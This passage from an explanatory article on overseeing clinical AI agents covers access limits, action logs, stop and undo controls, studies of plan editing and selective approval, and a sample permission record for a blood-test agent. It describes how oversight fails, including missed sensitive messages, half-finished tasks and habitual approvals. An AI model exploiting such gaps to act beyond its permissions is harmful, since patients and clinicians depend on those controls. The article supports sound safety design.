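| Log of actions | The agent does more than expected | An important entry is easy to miss |
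| List of unfinished work | The agent does less than expected | Someone has to be responsible for it |
| Stop button | The agent does more than expected | It may leave a task half done |

Hospitals can limit an agent's access with SMART on FHIR, a standard for controlling which health records software may use. They could, for instance, let an agent read test results but not change the medication list. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* reports that many vendors request broad access because it simplifies installation, and therefore advises hospitals to negotiate for the minimum the product needs. The paper also recommends logging an agent's actions in as much detail as a clinician's, including the patient, the record, the time and the result.

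Stopping an agent is not always safe. Feng and colleagues do not say what happens after someone presses their emergency off-switch. If an agent is stopped after cancelling a patient's appointment but before booking the next one, the patient is left without an appointment. A stop button should therefore show what the agent has left unfinished.

An undo button helps only if someone uses it soon enough. Liu and Liu distinguish reversing an action from putting a patient's care back on course. A clerk can restore a cancelled test in seconds, but if nobody notices the cancellation for six weeks, the best time for treatment may have passed.

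### What experiments have found

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people work better with an agent when they can change its plan or correct its steps. The study gave 248 participants six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out. The table shows how often it got the right result on three of the tasks and on average.

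| Task | No changes allowed | User can edit the plan | User can correct steps | User can do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plan that led the agent to miss a transaction | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Good plan | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Good plan, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing fixed a few flawed plans but made some good ones worse. Correcting steps helped with the itinerary, where the agent made its mistake after planning. None of the differences between the averages was statistically significant, and people who took part in both planning and execution reported a higher mental workload.

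Participants also found it hard to tell good plans from bad ones. In every group, trust matched the quality of the plan at most 27% of the time on the three tasks with flawed plans and at least 75% of the time on the three with good plans. That is roughly the pattern we would see if people trusted almost any plan that looked reasonable. The flawed plans all came from the riskier tasks, so the type of task may also have affected the results.

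All four groups judged the agent's plans, so the experiment tested the effect of letting users change a plan, not the effect of showing it to them. A preview could still correct users' expectations about what the agent will do, even if they cannot tell whether the plan is good. Today's agents probably write better plans than those in the study, so users would have fewer errors to fix and more chances to make a good plan worse.

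*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how often an agent should ask for the user's approval. In the study, 450 participants used an agent that spoke for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. Each participant had listed some personal information that the others should not learn. The agent asked before every message, only before messages that seemed to contain sensitive information, or never.

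When agents had access to all of a user's information, users whose agent asked for approval only at risky moments trusted it more than users whose agent asked every time. They also felt more in control, although they had fewer chances to intervene. Of these users, 68% noticed that the agent had included sensitive information in its messages, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who approved none. The groups seem to have had about 50 people each, so the gap between 68% and 62% is about three people and could easily be due to chance.

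Asking selectively also depends on recognising the risky moments. The separate model that screened the messages raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages, but missed about one in six of the messages that contained sensitive information. In a clinic, such a miss might mean a private diagnosis goes to the wrong person before anyone has a chance to stop it.

Neither experiment involved clinicians at work. There is even less evidence for staged rollout, because Utah's published results cover only the stage in which physicians approve every renewal.

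### A sample permission record

The following record is for an invented clinic whose agent handles blood test results. It uses Liu and Liu's levels, and its thresholds are untested illustrations. It follows *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* in treating the search for missing tests as a low-risk task that an agent can do automatically. Like *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, it requires a clinician to approve every order and every message about a patient's results.

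| Permission record | Blood test agent |
|---|---|
| Patients | Registered adults, except those who are pregnant or having cancer treatment |
| Owner | The clinic's lead doctor |
| Access | Can read results, medicines and contact details. Can write drafts, bookings and reminders. Cannot change medicines or diagnoses. |
| Valid | 1 March to 31 August 2027, or until the software changes |
| Pause and restart | Any clinician can pause the agent. Only the owner can restart it. |
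| Outside review | The patient safety office can demand a review at any time |

| Action | Level | Conditions | What staff see |
|---|---|---|---|
| List overdue tests | A0 | All covered patients | "Overdue, no test booked" |
| Suggest which results need attention | A1 | Earlier results are available | "Suggestion only, nothing sent" |
| Draft a message about a result | A2 | A clinician reads and sends each one | "Draft, waiting for Dr Khan since Monday" |
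| Draft an order for a repeat test | A2 | A clinician signs each one | "Not ordered, signature needed" |
| Book a test that a clinician has ordered | A3 | Within the dates on the order | "Booked for 12 May, cancel or change" |
| Remind a patient about a booking | A3 | No test results in the message | "Reminder sent, 9:10" |
| Respond to a dangerously abnormal result | Hand over | Alert the duty doctor at once, then the backup after 10 minutes | "Urgent, nobody has accepted this yet" |
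| Change a medicine or make a diagnosis | Not permitted | None | "A clinician must do this" |

| If this happens | The clinic does this |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot confirm the patient's identity | Withholds the action and asks a member of staff |
| Staff correct more than 2% of bookings in a month | Downgrades booking to A2 and tells everyone who uses it |
| The laboratory feed fails | Suspends bookings and reminders, and staff take over |
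| A draft waits for more than two working days | Alerts the owner |
| Someone proposes moving repeat orders to A3 | Has clinicians decide 1,000 cases before seeing the agent's drafts, then reviews the errors and the remaining risks |

Booking and ordering have different levels because a clinician has already decided that the patient needs a test before the agent books it. An agent that ordered tests by itself would be making that decision. The status labels matter as much as the levels because most staff will see them every day and may never read the rest of the record.

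### Paperwork, habit and pressure

Keeping such records takes work. A hospital with 20 agents, each with ten permitted actions, would have 200 entries. Reviewing each entry twice a year for half an hour would take 200 hours a year, not counting the time to collect evidence. Liu and Liu acknowledge that their measures for long-running agents need technical systems and clinicians' attention, and may add little for a limited task that ends with a clinician's review. A hospital could therefore write a full safety case only for actions at A3 or above and keep a short entry for the rest. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* suggests starting with an inventory of tools that already act without approval for each action.

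Clinicians can also start approving out of habit. Feng and colleagues list how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question. Pan and colleagues suggest asking clinicians to write specific reasons for riskier decisions, but a busy doctor could paste the same sentence every time. Under Utah's draft law, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, meaningful review requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. That seems to rule out approving 50 drafts with one click, but a doctor could still approve each draft without reading it. It is probably better to ask for fewer approvals, and only for decisions that need a clinician's judgement, than to make every approval slower.

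The pressure to widen permission may be hard to resist. Each month without a reported error looks like a reason to give the agent more authority, especially when staff are behind with their work. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of agents that ask American insurers to approve treatment in advance. A federal rule requires insurers to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days. The guide argues that the rule pushes hospitals to automate their side and skip safety requirements.

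A hospital gets some protection by setting the conditions for wider permission in advance, because nobody can then choose a standard to fit results they have already seen. But the owner could still rewrite the conditions under pressure, which is a good reason to let someone outside the team demand a review.

Liu and Liu note that restricting an agent may also harm patients who cannot see a clinician in time, and that hospitals should compare the restriction with the realistic alternatives. They warn against treating a shortage of clinicians as a reason for unlimited autonomy, because a clinic with few staff may take longer to notice a mistake and have fewer ways to correct it.
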